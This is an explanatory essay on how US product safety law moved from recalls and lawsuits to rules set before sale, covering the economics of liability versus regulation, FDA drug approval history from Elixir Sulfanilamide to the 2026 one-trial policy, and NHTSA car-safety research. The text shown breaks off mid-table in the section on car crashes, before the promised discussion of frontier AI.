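# How US product safety moved from recalls to rules set before sale, and whether the same conditions exist for frontier AI

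## What is the difference between a recall, a safety standard and approval before sale?

Some US product safety rules apply only after a product has hurt somebody, while others apply before it goes on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the rules for medicines, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces those for cars and their equipment. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers about 10,000 other types of product, from cribs to lawn mowers, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The Consumer Product Safety Act*. In all three fields, the government at first stepped in mainly after injuries, and Congress later added rules that apply before sale. Legislators now face a similar choice over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They can hold developers responsible after harm occurs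 or set conditions on release.

### One car seat under six kinds of control

Suppose a company sells only one product, a child's car seat, whose plastic shell sometimes cracks in a crash.

If lawsuits are the only control, the company can sell the seat as it pleases. A court considers the seat's safety only if a shell cracks, a child is injured and the parents sue. The parents then have to prove that the seat was defective and that the defect, not just the force of the crash, caused the injury. If they succeed, the company pays damages. Lawyers call this tort liability. It appeals to governments because nobody spends money judging seats that never fail.

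A recall can start earlier, though still after sale. If the seat has a defect or breaks a rule, the company notifies owners and repairs it, replaces it or refunds the price. NHTSA investigates owners' complaints and can order a recall if the company will not start one, but companies start most recalls themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, companies issued 947 of the 1,039 recalls in 2016 on their own findings and 92 under the influence of a finding by NHTSA. The CPSC generally has to hold an administrative hearing before it can order a recall, so it prefers to negotiate.

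The weakness of recalls is that many owners never respond. J.D. Power, a market research company, found that recalls between 2013 and 2015 had a completion rate of 67% when they covered fewer than 10,000 vehicles and 49% when they covered more than a million. States register cars but not car seats, so seat makers probably have even more trouble finding their customers.

A voluntary standard can act while the seat is still on the drawing board. An industry or consensus body writes it, and the company decides whether to follow it. Since it has no legal force unless a regulator adopts it, the company owes the government no proof. It can carry weight all the same. A large retailer may refuse seats that fall short, and since 1981 Congress has generally required the CPSC to defer to such standards before writing its own. (Early is not the same as strict, then. A recall order comes late and binds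 the company; a voluntary standard comes early and does not.)

The United States relies on self-certification for car seats. A federal rule sets out what a seat must do, and the maker certifies that its seat complies by putting a label on it. When a constituent of Representative Jim Bates of California asked how to get an "approval" for a European child seat, NHTSA's chief counsel, Erika Jones, replied that the agency does not approve seats. She added that the maker need not base its certification on any particular number of tests, or on any tests at all, as long as it exercises due care, though she recommended testing to newcomers. NHTSA checks compliance afterwards. For cars, according to the Congressional Research Service, the agency buys samples from dealers once a model is on sale, tests them at its own facilities and seeks a recall if they fail. The main difference from a lawsuit is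 that a company breaks the law by selling a non-complying seat, even if no child has been harmed.

Under third-party testing, an accredited laboratory must test the seat before the company may certify it. The company still signs the certificate, and no official has to approve the seat, but somebody other than the maker has produced the evidence before the first sale. Jones contrasted the American system with a similar European practice, in which makers had to have specified institutes test an item before they could sell it. US law does require laboratory tests for cribs and many other children's products.

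Premarket approval is the strictest of the three. The company cannot legally sell the seat until a regulator has reviewed the tests it required and approved the sale. The company would submit its crash results, wait, answer questions and perhaps run the tests again. If the evidence is unclear, the seat stays off the market, whereas under a recall system it would stay on sale. The US already regulates new medicines this way. The researchers Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, who have asked whether the same system would suit AI, call it approval regulation.

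Governments use these controls together. A seat with a proper label can still be defective, which exposes the maker to a recall and usually to lawsuits. The exception is preemption, in which a federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Tort law is mostly state law, so a preemptive federal standard can block some suits against a company that met it.

### Design standards and performance standards

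People often call the rules that apply before sale "design mandates". The phrase is useful for any binding requirement on how a product is built or must perform, but it covers two quite different ways of writing a rule.

A design standard requires or forbids a particular feature, as the CPSC's ban on cribs with a side that slides down does. A performance standard sets a test result and leaves the method to the maker. Most US car rules are of this type, including the main part of the car-seat rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 213. NHTSA's *Child Restraint Systems* describes the test, in which engineers fix the seat to a sled, strap in a child-sized crash-test dummy and simulate a frontal crash at 30 miles per hour. Safe Ride News' *FMVSS 213 Outline* (2018) lists the required results. The dummy's head injury score, which engineers calculate from the head's deceleration over at most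 36 milliseconds, must stay under 1,000. The chest's acceleration must stay below 60 times that of gravity. No load-bearing part may separate completely.

Those numbers don't specify what the shell is made of. Our imagined company could meet them by thickening the plastic, adding a steel frame or redesigning the harness. A design standard might instead have required a shell of a certain thickness. An inspector could check that with a ruler, but the standard would also have ruled out a better material that nobody had thought of yet.

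The two types can mix. The rules for car seats also require makers of booster seats to state a minimum weight for the child, which the updated version raises from 30 pounds to 40, according to the CPS Board's *FMVSS 213 Updates* (2025). A performance rule can come very close to specifying a technology. For example, NHTSA required new cars from model year 2012 to have electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid.

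Recalls also address products that people already own, while a new standard applies only to products made after it takes effect. When NHTSA (2023) issued an updated car-seat standard, known as 213b, it gave manufacturers until December 5, 2026 to comply. A seat made the day before that date has to meet only the older version, and its owner is not notified. A new standard therefore improves the products in use only as fast as people replace them, which is slow for cars. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2017 that nearly half the cars and light trucks on the road were more than 12 years old.

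### When does acting early beat paying afterwards?

Approval before sale can prevent harm, but requiring it for everything would make officials examine many seats that were never going to hurt a child, and they would sometimes reject good ones. In the best-known economic treatment of this trade-off, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell compared making firms pay for harm with regulating their conduct directly. He argued that the better choice depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a suit, and what each system costs to run.

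The case for waiting until harm occurs is stronger when the firm understands the danger better than the state does. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of a live wire. A state that does not know how likely anyone is to step on the wire cannot set a sensible penalty for leaving it exposed, but it can charge for an injury once one happens, because the injury is evidence of danger. The case for setting rules before harm occurs is stronger when the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and the user does not. Even then, the state could warn people instead, unless that is impossible or expensive.

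Rules also fit individual firms poorly when the regulator knows little about them. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the mathematical companion to the 1984 article, Shavell (1983) modeled a regulator who knows how risk varies across firms but not how much risk each firm poses. The regulator has to set one standard for all firms, and the best one is the level of care that suits a firm of average risk. Safer firms then take too much care and more dangerous firms too little. A performance standard eases part of this difficulty, since NHTSA has to know what forces injure a child but not how best to build a seat.

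The firm's ability to pay matters because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a precaution costs 6 and cuts the chance of a loss of 100 from 10% to 2%. The table shows the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) and the damages the firm can expect to pay if every victim sues.

| | Without the precaution | With it | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss to society | 10 | 2 | 8 |
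| Expected damages, firm that can pay 100 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Expected damages, firm that can pay only 50 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The precaution costs 6 and prevents 8 in expected harm, so the firm ought to take it. A firm that can pay the full 100 in damages will take it. A firm that can pay only 50 would save only 4 in expected damages, so it will skip the precaution. The threat of a lawsuit is too weak for any firm that can pay less than 75, because 8% of 75 is 6. Shavell notes that even a large firm can often do harm that is great in relation to its assets, so the problem isn't limited to small companies.

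A rule that applies before harm occurs can avoid this problem. If inspectors always notice a missing precaution, any fine above 6 makes the precaution worth installing, and the poorer firm can afford that. If they notice it one time in four, the fine must exceed 24, which the firm can still pay. If they notice it one time in ten, the fine must exceed 60, which is again more than the firm can pay. On Shavell's reasoning, physically preventing the act then starts to look attractive. Self-certified standards penalize the sale of a bad product, while premarket approval prevents it.

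Deterrence weakens in the same way when a firm might not be sued for the harm it causes. Harm may be hard to trace to its source, or spread so thinly over so many people that none of them sues. In Shavell's model, a firm's expected liability is the chance of an accident, times the chance of a suit, times the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller, so limited assets and a low chance of suit compound each other. The same precaution saves 7.2 in expected liability for a firm that can pay 90 and is always sued, and 6.4 for a firm that can pay 100 but is sued only 80% of the time. Both firms take the precaution. A firm that can pay only 90 and is sued only 80% of the time saves 5.76, so it skips the precaution. Courts could raise damages to make up for the missing suits, but that helps only if the firm has the money to pay them.

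Lawsuits usually cost less to administer than regulation. Most dangerous behaviour does no harm, so a legal system that waits for harm has far fewer cases. Shavell guesses that penalizing all the careless conduct that could lead to an ordinary tort would multiply the number of cases at least a thousandfold. Shavell (2012) adds that courts can examine a defendant's care closely because they do so only after an accident. Regulators save money by ruling on things that are easy to check and by sampling, as NHTSA does. Premarket approval loses the saving from sampling because officials have to review every new product.

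For the car seat, the four factors favour a standard over lawsuits alone. A small company could cause deaths and be unable to pay the damages, it is hard to prove after a violent crash that a cracked shell was to blame, and a sled test can cheaply show whether the shell holds. The factors are much less help in deciding whether to accept the maker's own word or have an outside laboratory do the testing.

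A government can also use both safety standards and liability. In the 1983 model, this is best unless the threat of suit is either complete or very weak. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it otherwise would, because liability pushes the riskier firms to go beyond it. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer instead argue that where an innovation is worth more to society than to the firm that makes it, fear of litigation can do real damage, and complying with safety standards set in advance should sometimes shield the firm from suits altogether.

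Shavell thought that American law's choices between liability and regulation were, broadly viewed, "socially rational", though in 2003 he called much of his discussion of the point "frankly conjectural". He may be right about where the law ended up, but a good reason to regulate can exist for decades before anyone acts on it.

Three American regimes show what it took to set rules before sale. For medicines, the FDA must approve a new product before it is sold. For cars and car seats, NHTSA writes standards, makers certify their own compliance, and recalls address many of the problems that appear after sale. For children's products such as cribs and toys, the CPSC enforces mandatory standards and requires testing by outside laboratories. The historical questions for each regime are which injuries came before the change, who had recorded them, whether a test existed to base a rule on, and who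 supported and opposed the law.

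## How did medicines come to need approval before sale?

In 1906 Congress made it a crime to ship a mislabeled drug between states. In 1938 it required companies to file evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress did not require FDA approval until 1962, when it banned the sale of any new drug the agency had not approved as safe and effective.

### The 1906 Act covered labels

The U.S. Congress's *Pure food act* (1906) barred companies from shipping a drug across state lines if it was "adulterated" or "misbranded". A drug was adulterated if it fell short of the strength or purity its maker claimed. A drug sold under a name listed in the *United States Pharmacopoeia*, the standard reference book of medicines, was also adulterated if it failed the book's tests, unless the maker printed its own standard on the bottle. A drug was misbranded if it imitated another product, if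 its label was false or misleading, or if the label omitted the amount of certain substances, such as alcohol, morphine, cocaine and heroin.

Government chemists tested samples of goods that companies were already shipping or selling. If a sample failed, the Secretary of Agriculture gave the maker a hearing and passed the case to a federal prosecutor. A court could order the goods seized and fine a first offender up to $200.

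The 1906 Act did not ban dangerous drugs. It forbade adding poison to food, but Congress could not simply copy that rule for drugs, because many useful medicines are poisonous in the wrong dose. David Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the Act's replacement, notes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the FDA could not stop the sale of a drug, however lethal, if the drug matched its own standard and carried an honest label.

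In 1911 the Supreme Court weakened the control over labels by ruling that the ban on false labels did not cover false claims to cure disease. Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, but this required the government to prove that a claim was "false and fraudulent", so a seller who sincerely believed in a useless remedy was safe. The government spent ten years and $75,000 getting fraudulent tuberculosis claims off the label of one former horse liniment. The producer of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold for diabetes, was acquitted. Banbar was harmless, but a diabetic who took it instead of insulin could die. This case is a good reason to test whether drugs work as well as whether they are poisonous, but Congress did not require proof that drugs work until 1962.

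In 1933 FDA officials and outside lawyers, including Cavers, drafted a new law. It would have let the FDA seize a drug that was dangerous when used as directed, but only after it went on sale. Cavers thought a licensing system would protect consumers much better, but that Congress would not have accepted one and scientists might not yet have known how to run it. The bill spent five years in Congress.

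### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a new and effective drug against streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. According to Carol Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, and its laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance. The company then shipped 240 gallons that nobody had tested for toxicity, although medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

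The medicine was 72% diethylene glycol (Jef Akst, *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, 2013). It killed 105 people, 71 adults and 34 children. Many of the children had only had a sore throat.

Reports of deaths in Tulsa reached the American Medical Association on October 11, and a New York physician alerted the FDA three days later. Massengill had already asked for the product back by telegram without warning that it could kill, and the FDA made the company send stronger telegrams. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search. They read order slips, tracked down 200 salesmen and, in South Carolina, found a bottle that a family had placed on the grave of a man the product had killed. They recovered 234 gallons and one pint, and less than six gallons had caused all the deaths.

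The FDA could legally seize the rest because it was misbranded. An "elixir" was by definition a solution containing alcohol, and Massengill's had none. If the company had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA could not have charged it with anything.

The wording of the 1906 Act explains why. Chemists found that the elixir contained what the company said it did, so it was not adulterated. The label did not mention the solvent, diethylene glycol, but the Act did not require labels to disclose it. The ban on added poisons applied only to food, so the FDA could have charged Massengill with adulteration if the firm had sold the same mixture as a drink. The firm's owner, Samuel Massengill, said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part," which was nearly right under the law in 1937.

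### The 1938 Act required a filing

Cavers points out that the bills already before Congress might not have prevented the disaster either. They would have given the FDA a better reason to seize the elixir, but only after somebody had noticed the deaths. Lawmakers therefore added a section on new drugs to the main bill, and the deaths also helped it pass.

The section covered any drug that experts did not generally recognize as safe. Before selling one, a company had to send the government full reports of its safety tests, a list of ingredients, a description of how it made the drug, samples and the proposed label. The company had to show that the drug was safe, and officials could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or did not show safety, or if there was too little information to judge.

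The deadline favored the company, however. An application took effect automatically on the 60th day after filing unless officials postponed the date, and they could not postpone it beyond the 180th day. To stop a drug, officials had to offer the company a hearing and issue an order with reasons.

Congress had considered a stricter rule. Senator Royal Copeland, a physician who sponsored the main bill, proposed that nobody could sell a new drug without a government notice that it was "not unsafe for use". The Senate passed that measure in May 1938, but the text that became law a month later came from a House bill by Representative Virgil Chapman, which used the deadline instead.

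Paul Wax, in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), describes the result as a change in the FDA's job, from confiscating bad drugs to overseeing the evaluation of new ones. *Part III* of the FDA's history of its own law puts the number of new drug applications at 13,000 by 1962, or about ten a week.

### Thalidomide and Frances Kelsey

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. As a graduate student in Chicago, she had helped with animal experiments on Elixir Sulfanilamide.

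Kelsey thought the safety reports on thalidomide were thin and told Merrell that its application was incomplete. She could not have shown that the drug caused birth defects, because nobody in the United States knew that it did. An incomplete application did not start the 60-day count, so the count restarted each time the company sent more data and she again judged it inadequate. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for a long time. She asked Merrell about this and for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961 doctors in West Germany linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Outside the United States the drug had harmed thousands of newborns.

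The 1938 law had therefore worked, but only because Kelsey kept objecting every couple of months while the company pressed her to stop. If she had missed one deadline, the drug would have gone on sale.

Thalidomide had reached some American patients anyway. The FDA identified 17 US cases of birth defects linked to the drug, according to *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, and had to start recovering supplies nationwide, 25 years after its search for the elixir. The 1938 Act exempted drugs that companies gave to qualified experts for investigation. Merrell had used this exemption to send tablets to more than a thousand doctors, many of whom kept poor records or never told their patients that the drug was experimental.

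### How hearings about prices produced a safety law

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been holding hearings on drug industry prices since December 1959, through a subcommittee on antitrust and monopoly. Companies charged far more for patented drugs than the drugs cost to make, and they promoted many new products that often differed little from the old ones. This raised the question of whether the new products worked, which the 1938 Act did not require anyone to show.

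Kefauver's bill, introduced in 1961, would have made companies license their patented drugs to competitors after three years and required proof of effectiveness. The industry fought the bill, and it stalled. Then in July 1962 the *Washington Post* reported the story of Kelsey and thalidomide. Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that October, without the licensing requirement. The provisions on official drug names, which let doctors prescribe without naming a brand, are probably the closest the law came to Kefauver's original aim of lowering prices.

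Oddly, the largest new requirement was proof of effectiveness, which would not have been needed to stop thalidomide. Thalidomide was unsafe, and the existing safety law had kept it off the American market. The effectiveness requirement came from the earlier hearings, and the scandal won enough votes to pass it.

### The 1962 amendments reversed the default

The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) barred the sale of a new drug unless "an approval of an application" was in effect. This was the law's central change, since the old text had required only that an application be in effect. Officials had 180 days either to approve the drug or to offer the company a hearing. If they missed the deadline, the company could complain but still could not sell the drug without approval.

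If the FDA receives ten applications a week and its staff can read eight properly, about a hundred are left over after a year. Under the 1938 rule, officials could delay those drugs for a few months, but then had to either object without reading the files properly or let the drugs go on sale. Under the 1962 rule, the drugs wait, so an overworked agency lets fewer drugs through instead of more.

The change also moved the burden of delay from the public to the company, which gave the company a strong reason to produce convincing evidence quickly. Premarket approval partly answers one of Shavell's arguments for relying on lawsuits, that the firm often understands the risk better than the state does, because the firm has to hand over much of what it knows before it can earn anything from a drug.

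Requiring approval before sale delayed new medicines. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas estimated from admittedly crude data that the FDA's average approval time rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. Regulators can easily become this cautious because patients injured by a bad drug can testify before Congress, while patients who die because a drug is still under review usually don't know that it exists.

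Effectiveness was the other large addition. The FDA now had to refuse a drug if there was no "substantial evidence" that it did what its label claimed. Congress defined this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts. A controlled trial compares patients who receive the drug with similar patients who do not. Most people with a sore throat recover whatever they take, so a doctor's impression that patients got better on a drug proves very little about whether it works. A seller could no longer rely on sincere belief in the drug, as the producer of Banbar had, or on testimonials.

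The amendments also let the government suspend an approval at once if a drug posed an imminent hazard, and required companies to report what happened to patients after approval.

### Trials in phases

Congress also tightened the investigational exemption that had let doctors give patients thalidomide without FDA approval. It allowed the FDA to require animal test results before any trial in people, and to require investigators to sign a promise that they would supervise the patients and not pass the drug on. Doctors had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their consent, with a wide exception for cases where a doctor thought this was not feasible or was against the patient's interests.

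The FDA's regulations of 1963 arranged human testing in three phases, which it still uses:

- In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few people, often healthy volunteers, to learn how the body absorbs and breaks it down and what dose is safe. Today's rules suggest 20 to 80 people.
- In phase 2, they give it to a limited number of patients who have the disease, up to several hundred, to look for signs that it works and for common side effects.
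- In phase 3, they run larger trials, with several hundred to several thousand patients, to find out whether the benefits outweigh the risks and what the label should say.

Testing drugs in a set order limits how many people are exposed to a danger before anyone has looked for it. About 20,000 Americans had been given thalidomide without such a sequence.

The old default still applies at the start of this process. Under today's rules, a company that files a plan for a first trial, with a few dozen volunteers under medical supervision, may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. The company cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

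### The drugs already on sale

Thousands of medicines had entered the market between 1938 and 1962 with evidence of safety alone. Congress treated their applications as approved and gave companies two years before the FDA could withdraw a drug solely for lack of evidence that it worked. A "grandfather" clause exempted older products that had never needed an application.

In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the rest, and the Academy set up specialist panels to judge the claims on each label. The FDA used their findings to withdraw products or make companies change labels. By 1984, 18 years later, the agency had dealt with nearly all of 3,443 products and had judged 1,051 of them ineffective.

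Companies resisted in court. USV Pharmaceutical, which sold products containing citrus bioflavonoid, submitted no controlled studies, so the FDA withdrew its approvals. The company sued, arguing that the grandfather clause protected it. In *USV Pharmaceutical Corp. v. Weinberger* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company because the clause did not cover drugs that had gone through the 1938 process. The FDA had now shown that it could remove existing products as well as refuse new ones, even though removal is harder when a product already has customers and a sales force.

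### Did the law cost patients new drugs?

In the same year, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the amendments. By his count, companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. A new chemical entity is a compound not previously sold as a medicine, so new brands and combinations of existing medicines are excluded.

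To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman built a model in which companies bring out new drugs in response to earlier demand. He measured demand using data including the number of prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on physicians' services. He fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962, forecast the number of new drugs in later years, and treated the gap between the forecast and the actual number as the effect of the law. By this method, the law accounted for the entire fall in new drugs. He also argued that most of the missing drugs would have worked, because ratings by hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association suggested that fewer than 10% of new compounds were ineffective, both before and after 1962. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug spending.

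The weakness is that the gap also includes the effects of anything else that changed around 1962, as Grabowski and colleagues noted, and several things had changed. Alexander Schmidt, an FDA commissioner in the 1970s, argued that chemists had already made the easier discoveries during the 1950s. Toxicity tests had become more elaborate, and companies might have adopted them anyway. The economist Stanley Lebergott pointed out that thalidomide had frightened doctors and manufacturers. He thought companies would have investigated fewer daring drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

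Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain. British companies worked with the same science and had more direct experience of thalidomide, but Britain did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. The table shows how many new compounds each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of research spending, in 1963 dollars.

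| Years | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By 1966–70 the American figure had fallen about sixfold and the British one about threefold. If the British fall reflects every cause except the new American law, the law accounts for the remaining factor of about two. Using regressions, the economists similarly estimated that regulation had raised the average cost of a new compound by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, more than a third of the total increase.

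So the trend was already partly under way, and Peltzman blamed the law for too much, but the law's share was still large. The estimate may be low because Britain began its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies hoping to sell in America also had to meet American requirements. The British figure also dropped sharply once Britain required proof of effectiveness. However, the comparison has only two years of British data from before the change, and the model treats all of 1962 as regulated although Congress did not pass the amendments until October.

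How much patients lost depends on how good the missing drugs would have been. Schmidt said that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed roughly level for 22 years, but most academic lists of important drugs showed a decline, as did at least one of the FDA's own. The review of older drugs is better evidence for the law. It found about 30% of the products ineffective, three times Peltzman's maximum estimate, though it included many combinations and copies while he counted only new compounds. Counting new drugs also misses a benefit of the law, that doctors now know whether the drugs they prescribe work. The FDA has said that a drug must also be effective to be truly safe.

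David Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, describes the reception of such studies among policymakers as "exceedingly chilly". He thought the balance was hard to assess because it depends partly on values that people do not share, which seems fair. The amendments probably about doubled the cost of a new drug, but Peltzman's method could not settle whether that was too much to pay for proof.

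### Why the FDA kept its power to refuse, and what it now asks for

Peltzman's argument did not persuade Congress to give up approval, probably in part because new drugs stay off the market until the FDA approves them. If an agency that writes standards loses its budget or its willingness to regulate, it stops writing them and new products go on sale as before. Delays at the FDA, by contrast, give companies a reason to lobby for more reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire staff with the money.

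Patients pushed for speed as well. In 1988, AIDS activists demonstrated at FDA headquarters for earlier access to experimental drugs. In 1992 the FDA adopted accelerated approval, which lets it accept an early sign of benefit, such as a laboratory measurement, and require the company to confirm the benefit after the drug goes on sale. FDA approval is also valuable to companies because doctors and insurers trust it. For all these reasons, the debate has mostly been about how much evidence the FDA should require and how quickly it should review it.

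The amount of evidence behind approvals has been falling for some time. The 1962 definition of substantial evidence uses the plural "investigations", which the FDA long took to mean at least two trials. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. BioPharma Dive reported that more than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 had a single pivotal trial. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Robert Kaplan (2026) examined every novel drug the agency approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, approvals most often had one supporting study.

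In February 2026 the FDA adopted a general policy of normally expecting one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence. Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA's center for vaccines and other biological products, and Martin Makary, the commissioner at the time, announced the policy in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026). The confirmatory evidence can come from laboratory work on how the drug acts, animal studies, other drugs of the same class, or records of ordinary medical care. The FDA may still ask for two trials in some cases. AJMC expects the largest effect on drugs for common diseases, since treatments for cancer and rare diseases often had only one trial already.

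Makary told STAT that one well-designed trial can have the same statistical power as two. The arithmetic partly supports him. By the usual convention, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial in one trial and a 0.0625% chance, or 1 in 1,600, of doing so in two independent trials. A single trial can match that if the FDA sets a stricter threshold and the company enrolls more patients. But it cannot protect against a flaw in its own design, such as an unusual group of patients or a biased way of measuring recovery, which a different team running a second trial might not repeat. Ferdous Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior FDA officials also objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

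The FDA has gone further for treatments tailored to individual patients. Prasad and Makary outlined a "plausible mechanism" route in November 2025, and the agency issued draft guidance on it on February 23, 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). When too few people share a genetic fault for an ordinary trial, this route would let the FDA rely more on strong evidence that a treatment corrects the fault. Later in 2026 the agency sought comments on a pilot in which outside institutions would help companies develop and review plans for first trials in people, according to RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*.

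Companies have begun to plan around the one-trial policy. A December 3, 2026 column in Clinical Supply Leader, *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, advises them on supplying a single decisive trial. But Congress has not changed the statute to require the policy. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *One and Done*, calls it a policy shift under authority the FDA has had since 1997, so a later commissioner could presumably go back to requiring two trials.

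The FDA can still say no for reasons that companies do not expect. Early in 2026 it declined to review Moderna's application for a seasonal flu vaccine, citing concerns about safety and effectiveness, then reversed that decision the day before it announced the one-trial policy. Vaccines need a license under a separate statute, but the default is the same, so Moderna could not sell the vaccine in the United States until the agency had reviewed and approved its application.

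## Why did Congress start regulating the design of cars in 1966?

No single disaster brought cars under federal rules the way Elixir Sulfanilamide did for medicines. Cars killed people a few at a time, every day. The Congressional Research Service lists 37,965 traffic deaths in 1956 and 50,894 in 1966. Americans were driving nearly 50% more miles by 1966, so deaths per 100 million miles fell from 6.05 to 5.50. But the improvement had stalled. *Cars and Carnage* (Tedlow and Hundt, 1992) cites a death rate that rose from 5.2 in 1961 to 5.5 over the next four years.

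Most people who worked on road safety blamed the driver, or "the nut behind the wheel" in the phrase of the time. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a history for the Federal Highway Administration, describes how the car industry backed better roads and more skilled drivers for decades while it built bigger and faster cars. The National Safety Council promoted careful driving with slogans nationwide. In 1956, Ford marketed a package of safety features called "Lifeguard Design", but the car sold badly and the industry dropped safety from its advertising.

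Whether a person survives a crash depends largely on what they hit and how suddenly they stop, and engineers can change both. Drivers make mistakes, especially when drunk, but the cause of a crash doesn't explain why one passenger walks away and another dies. A car's ability to protect people during a crash is called its crashworthiness.

### What a crash does to the body

Hugh De Haven, a pilot in the First World War, survived a serious crash and wondered why milder ones had killed other people. In 1942 he published an analysis of people who had survived falls of up to 150 feet. He concluded that the body can survive enormous impacts if something spreads the force and softens the stop. That year he began a project on plane-crash injuries at Cornell University's medical college, and a sister project on cars followed in 1953. The military helped fund this kind of research. According to Ralph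 Nader's foreword to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Safer Vehicles and Highways* (2021), the Pentagon had realized it was losing more airmen on American highways than in the Korean War.

A person moving at 30 miles per hour who stops evenly over two feet decelerates at about 15 times gravity. If the same person hits a dashboard that gives by only one inch, the deceleration is about 360 times gravity, because deceleration equals the square of the speed divided by twice the stopping distance. The car-seat standard's limit of 60 times gravity for a dummy's chest would correspond to a stop from the same speed over about six inches.

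The Cornell researchers collected reports of rural crashes in which at least one car occupant was injured, and worked out what had caused the injuries. Their clearest result was that occupants who were thrown out through a door were more likely to die than those who stayed inside. Most people had believed that being thrown out was safer, hence the phrase "thrown clear". *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Door Locks on Pre-1956 and Post-1955 Automobiles* (Garrett, 1962) summarizes the evidence. A front door came open in about 44% of the cars, and about 13% of occupants were thrown out through one. Of those, 12.1% died, compared with 2.5% of the people who stayed in.

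These raw figures probably exaggerate the danger of being thrown from the car, because people who are thrown out have often been in a harder crash. Taken at face value, they imply that keeping everyone inside would have cut deaths by a third. The Cornell team estimated a reduction of about a quarter, or 5,500 lives a year.

The team could check this once carmakers began fitting stronger locks, starting with the 1956 models. The new locks had a metal lip that stopped the latch from sliding apart when a crash twisted the door frame. Garrett compared 8,606 older cars with 5,529 newer ones, allowing for differences in speed and point of impact. In the newer cars, doors came open 33% less often, 40% fewer occupants were thrown out, and dangerous or fatal injuries were 12% less common. He estimated that the new locks would save about 1,800 lives a year if every car had them. He may have understated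 the benefit, since his records would have left out any crash in which the lock prevented every injury.

Seat belts could prevent more injuries than better door locks, but they worked only if people wore them, whereas a better lock protects even people who never think about safety. In a 1960 study with California, the Cornell team found that belts reduced major and fatal injuries by about 35%. But only about 3% of the 54,000 vehicles in the California data had belts, and only a third of the people who had a belt were wearing it, so roughly one occupant in a hundred was protected by one.

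The companies had acted on the evidence about doors but were slower to act on the rest of it. In 1957 Cornell and the insurer Liberty Mutual built a demonstration car with seat belts, head rests and a padded interior. The car did not run, according to The Henry Ford's *1957 Cornell-Liberty Safety Car*, but its features required no new inventions.

### The Haddon matrix

William Haddon, a physician who studied accidents at New York State's health department, gave the new approach its best-known form. In his 1967 talk *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, he divided every crash into what happens before, during and after it. The following year he set these phases against the factors at work in each, in a grid known as the Haddon matrix. Some versions, including the Iowa DOT's *Sample Haddon Matrix Applied to Motor Vehicle Crashes*, split the surroundings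 into physical and social environments.

Suppose that a man who has been drinking drifts across the center line at night and hits a woman driving the other way. The matrix for their collision might look like this:

| | Person | Vehicle | Surroundings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | The man is drunk and drifts out of his lane | Her headlights are dim and his brakes are worn | Only a painted line separates the two directions |
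| During | Neither driver is wearing a belt | Her steering column drives back into her chest, and his door bursts open | His car spins into a bridge pillar with no guard rail |
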